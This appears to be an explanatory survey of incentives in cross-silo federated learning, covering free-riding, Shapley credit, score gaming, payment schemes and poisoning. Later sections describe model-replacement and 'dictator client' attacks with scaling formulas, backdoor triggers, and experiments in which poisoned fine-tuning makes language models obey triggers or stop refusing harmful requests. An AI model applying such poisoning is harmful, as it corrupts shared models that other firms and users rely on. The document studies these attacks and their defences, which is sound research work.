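That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Bob already has a good model without contributing, and Alice would miss her target if she collected less. So the pair can get stuck at 149 records, although one record each would be enough and is also an equilibrium. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the equilibrium requiring the least data can require many times more than cooperation, with no upper limit. In some cases there is no equilibrium in which each firm settles on a definite amount. Some firm always wants to change its contribution, and when it does, another wants to change in response.

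Procaccia and colleagues suggest that a planner should tell each firm how much to contribute and then pay it exactly what the contribution cost. They call this rule pay-what-you-contribute. The planner works out the amounts from the firms' descriptions of their own data. A firm gains nothing by describing its data falsely to shift work onto others, because the payment covers its whole cost. It also wants the planner to get the amounts right so that the model meets its target.

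The planner can help fund these payments by charging each firm a fee, as long as the fee does not depend on what the firm reports. The fees may not cover all the payments, and Procaccia and colleagues expect some outside money or cost sharing to be unavoidable. The planner also has to check, without seeing the firms' records, that they contribute what it told them to.

### Choosing whom to help

A firm might agree to help some members of a federation but not others. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides firms into separate groups by two rules. A firm can benefit from others only if it also benefits someone else, which rules out free-riders. No firm's data may reach a competitor, directly or through the competitor's allies.

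Suppose banks A and B compete in one region and bank C operates in another. If C's updates improve B's model, A should not help C, because some of what C learns from A would pass to B. C can therefore join A or B, but not both. A trusted coordinator, such as an industry association, would collect each firm's list of competitors and form the groups. Chen and colleagues prove that no merger of groups allowed under these rules would make any of their members better off.

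If A to E all compete with one another, the rules put each firm in its own group. The same rules would have prevented the federated OpenFold3 project if its five drug companies had named each other as competitors. The approach can therefore help only when some of the firms are not rivals.

Two papers from 2026 keep everyone in one federation and let each firm adjust how much it contributes. In one of them, *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026), firms with different data decide how much synthetic data to generate with AI to fill the gaps in their own. Generating it costs money and also improves their competitors' models. In simulations on three sets of small images, stronger competition led firms to generate less and reduced their combined benefit. The paper then adds payments from firms whose models made larger errors on their own data to firms whose models made smaller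 errors. Larger payments led firms to generate more data and raised the combined benefit. Because the firms pay only each other, the federation needs no outside money.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) proposes a scheme without payments. In every round, each firm adjusts the number of records it trains on according to the cost of using them and the benefit it gets. Under certain conditions, these numbers converge to a Nash equilibrium while the shared model keeps learning. A firm that trains on fewer records also gets less weight in the average. In tests on two sets of small images, the shared model was about as accurate as with other methods. The scheme keeps firms from leaving, but at equilibrium they may still use much less data than they have.

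### Sharing the gains by contribution

According to Andrew Buchanan, drug companies that put a lot of data into a federation got little out of it. A federation could correct this by measuring what each member adds and paying the larger contributors or giving them better models.

Most proposals measure this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of any joint venture. Imagine that the firms join one at a time, and record how much the model improves when each one arrives. A firm's contribution depends on who is already there, so take the average over every possible order of arrival. For firm i in a federation of K firms, this average is

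φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of firms without i, |S| is the number of firms in the group, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on that group's data.

Suppose firms A, B and C want to divide the credit for a model. The model is right 50% of the time with no data, 70% with only A's or only B's data, and 60% with only C's. It is right 80% of the time with A's and B's data, 76% with C's and either A's or B's, and 84% with all three. The table lists the percentage points that each firm adds in each order in which the firms could join.

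| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 13.67 | 13.67 | 6.67 |

The three averages add up to 34, the rise in percentage points from 50% to 84%. Firms that contribute equally get equal scores, and a firm that adds nothing to any group gets zero. If the shared model earned the federation $34 million, A and B would receive $13.67 million each and C $6.67 million. Without such payments, C would gain the most from joining, since its accuracy would rise by 24 points and A's by only 14.

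An exact calculation requires v(S) for every possible group of firms, which means training a model for each group. Five firms can form 31 groups with at least one member (2⁵ − 1), and ten firms can form 1,023. At MELLODDY's fastest speed of about a day and a half per model, training 1,023 models one after another would take more than four years.

Some approximations take less computation. The coordinator can keep each round's updates, combine them as if only some of the firms had taken part, and test the results without further training. To do this, it has to see each firm's update, which secure aggregation would hide, as *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Another approximation, leave-one-out, compares the full model with one that lacks a single firm. It would give A and B 8 points each and C 4, only 20 of the 34 points in total, because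 A and B have partly overlapping data and neither seems essential while the other is there.

### Gaming the scores

A firm can raise its Shapley value without contributing anything new by joining twice. Suppose A registers a subsidiary, A2, that holds a copy of A's data. The model doesn't improve, but A and A2 together score 15.67, compared with 13.67 for A alone. B's score falls to 12.17 and C's to 6.17. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a party never loses by copying itself, provided that each party adds less when more of the others are already present.

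*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports a test with handwritten digits. One party had examples of 0 and 8, and another had 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies of itself, the combined score of that party and its copies rose, and the honest party's score fell. The second party no longer gained from copying itself once the researchers replaced accuracy with a different measure of a group's value. Federations of known companies can also refuse to admit the same owner twice, although a large corporation with several subsidiaries may have a legitimate claim to more than one seat.

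Contribution scores can be unreliable even when everybody is honest. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with five contributors, a number chosen because real federations are small. In one, the first contributor's images were all labeled correctly and the fifth's were labeled at random. A fast approximation of the Shapley value gave them shares of 0.203 and 0.189, a difference well within the random variation between runs. Payments based on these scores would have been almost equal. A simpler measure, which compares the direction of each update with the average, separated the two contributors better, at 0.215 and 0.173.

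Pejo and colleagues also had one contributor choose its update to maximise its own score. In a test on census records, where all five contributors had similar data, this raised its approximate Shapley score by 236% on average. The attack made the payments less fair but did not harm the shared model, since the updates that scored highest were also good for the model. In a second attack, a contributor lowered a chosen rival's score while keeping the harm to the model below a set limit.

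These attacks assume that the attacker sees the other firms' updates before sending its own and knows the data on which the coordinator tests the model. The attacker needed all the test data to raise its own score, but only 1% to 3% of it to lower a rival's. An outsider would struggle to get any of this information. But in most of the consortia Kuo and colleagues heard about, a member also runs the coordinator, and that member would already have it.

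Firms can also cooperate to raise each other's scores. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) covers networks with no coordinator, in which contributors rate their neighbours. In one test, dishonest contributors added a fixed bonus to each other's ratings, and their total scores rose until the researchers added countermeasures. When a coordinator does the scoring, firms have no ratings to falsify, but they could still coordinate their updates or agree to declare less data, as in the Expedia test.

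Some cooperation among members is useful, such as sharing the cost of an audit. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, distinguish such cooperation from collusion by its effect on the people who use the model. They count an agreement as harmful if the model's real performance is worse with it than without it, whatever happens to the official score. They measure the damage from gaming in a similar way. If the model's real value would be 80 with honest members and is 72 when they chase the score, the "price of gaming" is (80 − 72) / 80, or 10%.

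Kim and colleagues then ask how heavy the penalties should be. If they are too light, firms still gain by cheating, and if they are too heavy, firms also give up useful cooperation for fear of being wrongly punished. They state that the lightest penalty that stops cheating is never heavier than the heaviest one under which firms keep up useful cooperation, but their proof does not establish this. If a firm gains 10 from cheating and 1 from useful cooperation, and an audit is equally likely to flag either, the lightest penalty that stops the cheating is ten times the heaviest one under which the useful cooperation continues. The federation then needs a better audit before any penalty can stop the cheating without also ending the useful cooperation.

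## When does it pay a firm to send false updates?

MELLODDY's designers assumed that a company would never gain by sending false updates. Their risk analysis covers only honest-but-curious companies, which train as agreed but try to learn their competitors' secrets from what they see. Oldenhof and colleagues leave out poisoning because, they argue, false training data can reduce accuracy more for the company that supplies it than for the others. A company that needs a good model would then have no real incentive to attack.

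The evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Together or Alone* (Pejó, Tang and Biczók, 2017).

### An experiment with film ratings

Pejó and colleagues took about a million film ratings from MovieLens and ten million from Netflix, and divided each set between two simulated companies with different users. The companies took turns training a shared recommendation model. Both got better predictions this way than by training alone, however unevenly the ratings were split.

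Each company could also protect its users' privacy by deleting some of its ratings or adding random noise to them. When the two companies had equal amounts of data, a company's own deletions and noise reduced its accuracy more than the other company's did. Pejó and colleagues concluded that a company trying to undermine a competitor in this way would hurt itself more than the competitor.

The experiment did not test sabotage, however. The companies degraded their data to protect privacy, and their payoffs depended only on their own accuracy and privacy. A footnote leaves the case of competing companies to future work. A saboteur that loses more accuracy than each of its victims may still benefit if they are competitors. If firm E loses 2% of its accuracy and the other four firms lose 1% each, E is worse off if the firms serve different customers, but may gain if they compete for the same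 ones.

The companies in the experiment also had to learn from their own corrupted ratings, but a firm that sends false updates to the coordinator can still train on its accurate ratings.

### A game in which lying costs nothing

Dorner, Konstantinov, Pashaliev and Vechev (2023) built a model of competitors that do exactly this. Each of N firms has a private sample of data and uses it to estimate the same unknown quantity. The firms send their estimates to a coordinator, which returns the average. This is roughly what happens to one parameter in one round of federated training. Firm i's reward is

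Rᵢ = (average squared error of the other firms) − λᵢ · (squared error of firm i)

so the firm gains when its rivals are wrong and loses when it is wrong itself. The number λᵢ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. Instead of its true estimate xᵢ, the firm can send

mᵢ = xᵢ + αᵢ · ξᵢ + bᵢ

where ξᵢ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of one, αᵢ sets the size of the noise, and bᵢ is a fixed shift.

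When the coordinator returns the average, firm i can subtract the contribution of the noise it added to its own message. It then has exactly the estimate it would have had if it had been honest. Its rivals do not know the noise and cannot remove it. Lying therefore always increases the rivals' errors without making firm i's own estimate worse, so the firm benefits from lying however large λᵢ is.

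Suppose that, in the model, a firm working alone has an error of 1. If firms A to E are all honest, averaging reduces each firm's error to 0.2. If E instead adds noise of variance v, averaging over five messages divides the noise by 5 and its variance by 25, so A, B, C and D each have an error of 0.2 + v/25. When v is 20, their error is 1, and they gain nothing from joining. E subtracts its own noise and still has an error of 0.2, and its reward rises by 0.8.

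If E could not subtract the noise, its own error would rise by 0.8 too. Its reward would then change by 0.8 · (1 − λ), a gain only if λ is below 1, that is, if E cares more about its rivals' errors than about its own. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore depends on whether a cheating firm can keep a copy of the model without the noise.

For N firms, the noise wipes out the others' gain when 1/N + v/N² = 1, or v = N(N − 1).

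| Number of firms | Error if all are honest | Noise variance that removes the others' gain | Typical size of that noise, compared with the error in an honest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12 | 3.5 times |
| 5 | 0.20 | 20 | 4.5 times |
| 10 | 0.10 | 90 | 9.5 times |

The noise would be hard to spot in a federation of two, where it is about as large as the ordinary difference between two honest messages, but it would stand out in a federation of ten.

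The victims can defend themselves by relying less on the shared average. If A suspects E and takes the midpoint between the shared average and its own estimate, its error is 0.6 instead of 1. But E can respond by adding more noise, and A should then give the shared average even less weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every firm adds a finite amount of noise, even if firms choose their strategies at random. As long as a firm gives any weight to the others' messages, the others gain by making them noisier, and in the end nobody benefits from the federation.

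The proof covers a single round in which every firm wants to know the same quantity. Firms can lie without penalty and by any amount, and the result depends heavily on the last assumption. Dorner and colleagues also solve a version in which firms limit the noise they add, perhaps because an extreme message would expose them. Every firm then adds as much noise as the limit allows, but the firms can still get much of the benefit of sharing. With five firms, each firm's error is 0.33 if the noise can be as large as the error in an honest message, 0.56 if it can be twice as large and 0.71 if it can be three times as large. These errors are all higher than the 0.2 they would get if they were all honest, but lower than they would get working alone.

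### Many rounds instead of one

A cheating firm finds it harder to remove its own noise when training takes hundreds of rounds. Suppose E adds 0.50 to its update for one parameter, which moves the shared model by 0.10. E can subtract 0.10 from its own copy, but A, B, C and D compute their next updates from the wrong value. To recover a clean model, E would have to work out what updates they would have sent without the noise.

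This is possible in very simple models, because the others' response follows a known formula. In a neural network, their response depends on their data, which E cannot see. A company that sabotaged MELLODDY would have had to keep up such a correction over at least 1,000 exchanges. MELLODDY also audited the software each company ran, so the simplest way to lie was to feed that software false data, which is close to what Pejó and colleagues tested.

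In Dorner and colleagues' model of longer training, a firm can subtract only the noise it added in the final round. They note that the one-round game is a special case of this model and that firms often have an incentive to lie aggressively, but they do not prove in general that sabotage benefits a firm over many rounds. In their main theorem for this setting, they prove that suitable payments can make a firm's best choice of noise as small as the federation likes, and that the shared model then improves about as fast as it would with honest firms.

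The theorem applies to stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random sample of the data. It assumes that the error has a single lowest point and rises steadily away from it, which is not true of neural networks. It also assumes that all firms draw fresh data from the same population in every round, choose their noise levels in advance, and add noise with no consistent direction. The theorem does not cover a firm that adapts its false updates after watching the shared model, pushes a parameter steadily one way, or plants a backdoor.

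Some evidence from longer training comes from networks without a coordinator, where every contributor receives the others' models and averages them itself. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) simulated a group of selfish contributors that sent true models to each other and false ones to the rest. When 30% of the contributors were selfish, their final models were at least 11% more accurate than the others' on a standard set of small photographs. So cheats can keep a clean copy over many rounds if they can send different models to different contributors. E cannot do that when one coordinator sends all five firms the same model.

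Even without a coordinator, the cheats depended on their victims. Jia and colleagues had them wait to cheat until everybody's model was fairly good, because honest contributors whose models are spoiled at the start have nothing useful to share. When the cheats instead ruined the others' models and trained only among themselves, they lost the benefit of joining. This supports part of the MELLODDY designers' argument, that a firm can learn from its rivals only if it leaves their models good enough to learn from.

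Adding noise over many rounds would therefore damage E's own copy along with its rivals' copies, and would be worthwhile mainly if λ is low. That could be true in the price war that Werner and colleagues describe, where firms with equally good models earn nothing. It is less likely among drug companies working on different diseases. If the victims keep their own models to fall back on, as MELLODDY's companies did, ordinary sabotage can take away only what they gained by joining.

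### Pulling the model towards one's own data

A firm can also gain from sending false updates even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) show in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that differences between firms' data are enough to create this incentive. Each firm wants a model that works for its own customers, while the federation seeks the best compromise, so a firm can shift the compromise in its favour by exaggerating its updates.

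They give an example with four contributors and a model with one parameter. Contributor 1 would like the parameter to be 0, contributor 2 would like 1, contributor 3 would like 2 and contributor 4 would like 0.5. Contributor 3's error rises three times as steeply as the others' when the parameter moves away from its ideal. If all four are honest, training ends at 1.25. If contributor 1 sends updates three times their true size, it ends at about 0.94. Working out the errors from their formulas gives:

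| | Error if all are honest | Error if contributor 1 triples its updates |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Contributor 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Contributor 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| Contributor 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Contributor 1 gains the most. Contributors 2 and 4 gain a little because their ideals also happen to be below 1.25, and contributor 3 bears the whole loss. No one had to subtract any noise, and contributor 1 uses the same shared model as everybody else. The false updates make the model better for the firm that sends them, so the argument that a poisoner hurts itself most does not apply here.

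Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, quantify the effect of false updates when contributors jointly estimate an average. In a group of five, if E triples its updates at every step, the part of its error that comes from compromising with the other four falls to (5/7)², or 51%, of what it was. The average error of all five rises by (2/7)², or 8%, of the squared distance between E's ideal and the honest result. In this simple setting, tripling its updates has the same result as claiming 600,000 records instead of 200,000, because both raise E's weight from 20% to 43%.

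Other firms can exaggerate their updates too. Chakarov and colleagues find that when every contributor in a large group chooses how much to exaggerate, contributors exaggerate on average, and all of them end up with a larger error than if everyone had been honest.

For a federation like A to E, this seems a more likely reason to cheat than sabotage. A bank with many farmers among its customers can gain from exaggerating its updates, whether or not it competes with the other four. Synchronised training rounds like those Apheris used would not prevent the exaggeration.

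### Charging firms for disagreeing

Dorner and colleagues propose making dishonesty expensive. After each round, firm i pays a charge of

C · (distance between its message and the average message)²

and receives an equal share of the charges that the other firms pay. The number C sets how heavy the charges are. All the money stays within the federation, and if the firms are equally honest, each expects to pay as much as it receives.

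In the one-round example, E's noise of variance 20 puts its message far from the average. The noise also shifts the average, so the other firms' messages look slightly wrong and E receives a little of what they pay. E's expected net payment is 0.6 · C · 20, or 12C, and its expected gain from sabotage is 0.8. If C is 0.1, E pays 1.2 on average and so loses 0.4 by cheating. Cheating is unprofitable when C is above 1/15, whatever the size of the noise. For N firms the threshold is 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1), and above it honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

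This requires the federation to know what a rival's extra error is worth to E in money, or at least an upper limit on it. Where money is unsuitable, Dorner and colleagues propose that the coordinator add noise to the average it returns to each firm, with more noise the further that firm's message was from the average. A firm that cheats then makes its own result worse as well as its rivals'.

This second remedy does not work on a firm that ignores the coordinator's answer and relies entirely on its own data. Such a firm loses nothing when the answer is noisy, so it could send as much noise as it liked. Their original proof missed this case, and they found the error while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. The corrected theorem holds only for firms that want to improve their own estimate at least a little. The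 version with payments does not need this condition, because a firm cannot avoid paying by ignoring the answer.

### What the experiments tested

Dorner and colleagues tested the payments on neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. One network was trained to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, a collection of 817,851 images by 3,597 writers, and the other to classify the mood of Twitter messages. Each writer was a contributor, and the simulation drew three at random in each of 10,650 rounds. A third of the writers added noise to their updates. Without noise, the models were right 86% of the time on the characters and 68% of the time on the Twitter messages.

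| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level | 9 | 5 |
| Resulting increase in the model's error score | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| Highest charge rate C reported for honest contributors | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total charge that 90% of contributors stayed below when all were honest | 0.006 | 0.034 |

On FeMNIST, a charge rate of 0.00005 was enough to make noise at level 9 unprofitable. Even at four times that rate, most honest contributors paid far less than the damage such noise did. Twitter needed heavier charges, and honest contributors could pay more than 40% of the damage. Combining updates by their median instead of their average reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but cheats could make up for it by adding more. The charges also worked with the median.

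In these tests, the simulated cheats' reward was the error of the final shared model minus charges, with no weight on their own accuracy. The results therefore show that charges can discourage even a contributor that only wants to do harm, but they do not show how often a firm that needs the model would want to cheat. On FeMNIST, noise above level 6 regularly made training break down in at least one of ten runs, which such a firm would also want to avoid.

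The set-up also differs from a federation of firms in that a writer took part in about nine rounds on average, whereas E would take part in all of them and face a charge every time. Small charges for honest differences could add up.

The main weakness of this remedy is that it also charges firms for honest differences. Suppose E's customers are unusual, and its honest estimate lies two units away from the other firms', where one unit is the typical error of a firm working alone. With C at 0.1, E would expect to pay 0.24 in the one-round game for telling the truth. Dorner and colleagues warn that firms expecting to be outliers may not join, although their data may be what the model most needs. They also expect the charges to work less well against a group of firms large enough to move the average.

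The coordinator also has to see each firm's update to work out the charge, which secure aggregation would prevent.

### Payment schemes since 2024

Chakarov and colleagues designed payments for firms whose data differ. Their scheme covers both exaggerated updates and added noise, and requires only that honest firms' updates be similar in size, not in direction. They tested it on FeMNIST, on Twitter messages and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and found that it removed the incentive to cheat in all three. It also worked when contributors took several training steps between exchanges, as firms usually do, although the proofs cover only the one-step version.

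Chen and Wang argue that earlier schemes still leave firms with a small reason to cheat in every round, so the total gain from cheating can grow without limit as training goes on. In their own scheme, neighbouring contributors in a network without a coordinator compare how abruptly their parameters have changed, and the one with the more abrupt change pays the other. They prove that this keeps the total gain finite. They also write that the earlier schemes leave a lasting error in the model, but that does not seem to be true of Dorner and colleagues' scheme, whose proven limit on excess error shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

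Chen and Wang's scheme works on firms that want a good model. They acknowledge that a firm that only wants to sabotage the model might even be paid for sending very small updates, since its parameters would change less than its neighbours'.

Another approach pays firms when their updates agree in direction. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, look only at whether each firm's update raises or lowers each parameter. A firm earns money when it and another firm move the same parameter in the same direction, and loses money when its move on one parameter matches the other firm's move on an unrelated one. Matches on unrelated parameters happen by chance, so this penalty stops a lazy firm from earning anything by raising every parameter.

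An older payment rule rewarded any regular relationship between two firms' answers, including consistent disagreement. Witt and colleagues tested it with one contributor that reversed the direction of every change. The shared model got worse, but that contributor still received its full payment. Their own rule paid it less than it paid the others. They prove that honesty earns the most under their rule as long as fewer than half of the contributors deviate and each honest contributor is right about the direction more often than not. But because the payment depends only on directions, it does not by itself discourage a firm from tripling the size of its updates.

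All these schemes judge a firm by comparing it with the other firms. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a test set that no contributor has seen. The contributors give their data to a trusted mediator, but might add noise to them to stop others from benefiting. The mediator scores each group of contributors by how probable the group's data make the hidden test data, then divides the reward with the Shapley value or a similar rule. A contributor that doesn't know the test data expects its highest score from submitting its true data, if it expects the others to be honest.

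This gives a firm with unusual data a better chance of a high score, because it doesn't have to resemble the others, but only if the test set includes cases like its own. The proof covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities directly from the data, and Sim and colleagues leave ordinary neural networks to future work. They also explain that a simple accuracy score would not be enough, because a contributor could plant a backdoor without changing any of the model's answers on the test set.

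Comparing averages can also miss false submissions when firms share data instead of updates. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) reports that checks based on the means of the submitted data fail when the data are not normally distributed. The paper proposes comparing the full distribution of each firm's values, which is harder to fake than a mean.

Firms may also have a good reason to add noise, which is to protect their customers' privacy. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) studies competing firms that report to a platform, which combines the reports into an estimate for all of them. The paper proves that adding privacy noise to every report can make the firms willing to share. Each firm still knows its own exact figure but reports a noisy one, so it gives away less. If a federation agrees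 on one noise level for everybody, Dorner and colleagues' charges cancel out on average, and a firm pays only for adding more noise than the rest.

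## How much damage can one dishonest contributor do?

If the coordinator takes a plain weighted average and does not check the size of the updates, one dishonest contributor can move the shared model as far as it likes in a single round. A contributor with a smaller weight only has to send a larger update.

### What the average allows

Take the round in which one parameter started at 1.00 and firms A, B, C and D proposed changes of +0.10, +0.20, +0.05 and +0.15. After weighting, these four changes add 0.10. Suppose E wants the parameter to end the round at 2.00. E has to supply the remaining 0.90 with a weight of 0.2, so it sends an update of 4.50. In general, if wₜ is the current value, x the value E wants, and S the weighted sum of the other firms' updates, E sends

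u_E = (x − wₜ − S) / 0.2

There is always a number that does this, whatever the other firms send. E does not know S, but honest updates shrink towards the end of training, so E can treat S as zero. Here E would send 5.00 and the parameter would become 2.10.

E has to enlarge its change only fivefold to get this result, while a phone with a weight of 0.001 would need a thousandfold increase, which a coordinator would almost certainly notice.

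*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) described an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains the model it wants, then enlarges the difference between that model and the current shared model enough to survive the averaging. A smaller enlargement replaces the shared model only in part but can still plant a backdoor. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) showed that one contributor acting alone could enlarge its update and make the model misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence.

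If the coordinator scaled every update down to at most 0.20, E could move the parameter by no more than 0.04 per round. Over 25 rounds, that could still add up to 1.00 if the other firms' updates didn't offset the change.

The other firms' updates usually counteract a dishonest firm's. In the simplest case, each firm's update moves a parameter the same fraction of the way towards the value that suits its data, and training settles at the average of those values. If the data of firms A, B, C and D favour 1.00 and E's false data favour 2.00, the parameter ends at 1.20. So if one of five firms trains on false data but sends updates of ordinary size, it moves the parameter about a fifth of the way from the honest value to the one it wants.

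That fifth is an average over all kinds of cases. Suppose E has 3,600 records of a rare type of fraud and each of the other firms has 100. E then supplies 90% of what the model learns about that fraud without lying about anything, and the others have few examples with which to check it. *BadFU* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker who takes over a hospital specialising in certain diseases can greatly influence how the model handles those diseases.

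### Overstating the number of records

E can also raise its weight by declaring more records than it has. It would have to claim 800,000 records, as many as the other four firms together, to hold half the total weight, and 7.2 million to hold 90%.

A larger weight does not let E push a parameter further than its own update goes, because the weights always add up to one and the average stays between the lowest and highest proposals. But the update itself looks ordinary, so a limit on size would not catch it. E can also combine a larger weight with a larger update. With half the weight, it needs only to double its update to replace the model.

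*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and describes a second version, in which an attacker with very little data claims a normal amount. If E has 10,000 records and declares 200,000, each of its records counts as much as twenty of A's. A firm could do this simply to hide that it is free-riding.

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage on a standard set of small photographs. There were 100 contributors, ten in each round, and one reported three times the data it had. In a round of ten equal contributors, that would raise its weight from 10% to 25%. The shared model's accuracy fell by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training method, and varied more from round to round. The same lie would give E 43% of the weight,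 so the damage among five firms could well be larger. The damage also depends on how unusual the liar's data are, since extra weight does little harm if everybody's data are alike.

Wu and colleagues propose a way to check each firm's reported record count. Training on more records takes more steps, so the coordinator can estimate the number of records from how far the parameters moved and the typical step size. With this check, accuracy was nearly the same as when everyone was honest. However, the contributor calculates some of the figures used in the estimate, and a firm willing to falsify its record count could falsify those too. It could also train on three copies of each record, which would probably make the estimate match the false count.

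Known firms can't overstate their data counts as easily as anonymous phone users can, because competitors have some idea of each other's size. A bank with two million customers would struggle to justify declaring 7.2 million account holders. The federation could also ignore declared counts and weight every firm equally, though MELLODDY got worse models when it moved toward equal weights.

### Damage that the other firms notice

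An attacker can make the shared model worse at its ordinary work. If the damage is large, the other firms will notice, because each can test the model on its own records and compare it with a model it trained alone, but they can't tell from this which firm caused the damage.

*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) describes the most extreme recent example, a "dictator client" that tries to erase everyone else's contribution and keep only its own. It can do this because it receives the shared model after every round. In the example above, E honestly sent 0.00 in the first round and saw the parameter rise by 0.10, so it knows that the other firms caused the whole rise. If it includes −0.50 in its next update, this adds −0.10 to the weighted average and cancels that rise. By repeating this, E removes each round's honest contributions one round later, so only those from the last round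 survive. Meanwhile, it adds the changes it would have made by training alone.

Alipour and Amiri tested this with five contributors who all took part in every round. Each held images of two of the ten digits, so one had only 0s and 1s, the next only 2s and 3s, and so on.

| | Accuracy on the attacker's own images | Accuracy on the other four contributors' images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all honest | 66% to 96% | 66% to 96% |
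| Handwritten digits, one dictator | 94% to 99.6% | 0% |
| Small photographs, all honest | 13% to 53% | 13% to 53% |
| Small photographs, one dictator | 65% to 77% | 0% |

The ranges cover all five contributors, each of whom took a turn as the dictator.

The zeros are largely due to how the data were split. A model trained only on 0s and 1s never predicts "7". Firms A to E have the same kinds of records, so if E were the dictator, A, B, C and D would get roughly the model that E could have trained by itself. That model would be worse than the honest shared model but much better than useless.

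The attack also gives E almost nothing it could not get by leaving the federation. The attack makes sense only if E wants its rivals to have a bad model, or if the federation pays by measured contribution and E wants a larger share, a motive that Alipour and Amiri mention. If all five firms attack at once, the model learns nothing and its errors grow each round.

A test on news articles, with four contributors who each had one topic, gave less consistent results. Three of the four, when acting as dictator, got a model that was right on all of their own articles and none of the others'. When the fourth attacked, the model scored 0% on everyone's articles, including the attacker's. In the digit experiment, dropping one random contributor from each round did not stop the attack. Limiting the size of updates stopped a lone dictator, because undoing four firms' work takes an unusually large update.

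### Backdoors

A backdoor barely changes ordinary accuracy. Suppose a shared fraud model classifies about 95% of card payments correctly, and E has trained it to approve any payment with a certain rare combination of amount and merchant code. If one in 100,000 of A's test payments has that combination, the backdoor lowers A's measured accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

An attacker can plant a backdoor because a model with millions of parameters can learn a special rule for rare inputs without changing its answers to the rest. The records of A, B, C and D contain few or no such inputs, so training on them does little to remove the rule directly. The attacker's updates also need to look unusual only for a while. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) found that the signal of a backdoor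 in the updates rises quickly, peaks and then fades. It fades because the model makes few errors on the triggered inputs once it has learned the rule, which leaves little to correct.

However, averaging limits what a single attacker can do. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, averaging cancels most of an update that the attacker has not enlarged, and the shared model soon forgets the rest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also expects a lone attacker's backdoor to fade, and considers model replacement less realistic.

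Some backdoors last much longer. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, tested model replacement on two text models, with attackers controlling a tenth of the contributors. The backdoors still worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs 200 rounds after the attack ended. One model's ordinary accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then recovered. The model's tendency to forget a backdoor is a smaller obstacle for firm E than for a phone, because E can renew the backdoor in every round until training ends.

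### Experiments with language models

Three experiments from 2026 come close to the size of a real cross-silo federation. In each, ten contributors fine-tuned a language model with seven or eight billion parameters, exchanging only a small set of added parameters. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attackers planted backdoors that made the model give their chosen answer when the prompt contained a certain word or phrase. Half of each attacker's training examples were false, and the attackers enlarged their updates by a fifth. Zhao and colleagues also used trigger words, but only a tenth of the affected contributors' examples were false. In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the attackers trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers so that the model would stop refusing such requests.

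| Experiment | Bad contributors | Contributors in each round | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 10 | Backdoor works 10% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 10 | Backdoor works 16% of the time |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 10 | Backdoor works less than 1% of the time |
| Tao and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 3 | Safety score falls from 76 to 21 out of 100 |

The table includes two attackers among ten firms because together they have the same weight as one attacker among five. The cases still differ because two attackers can do things that one cannot.

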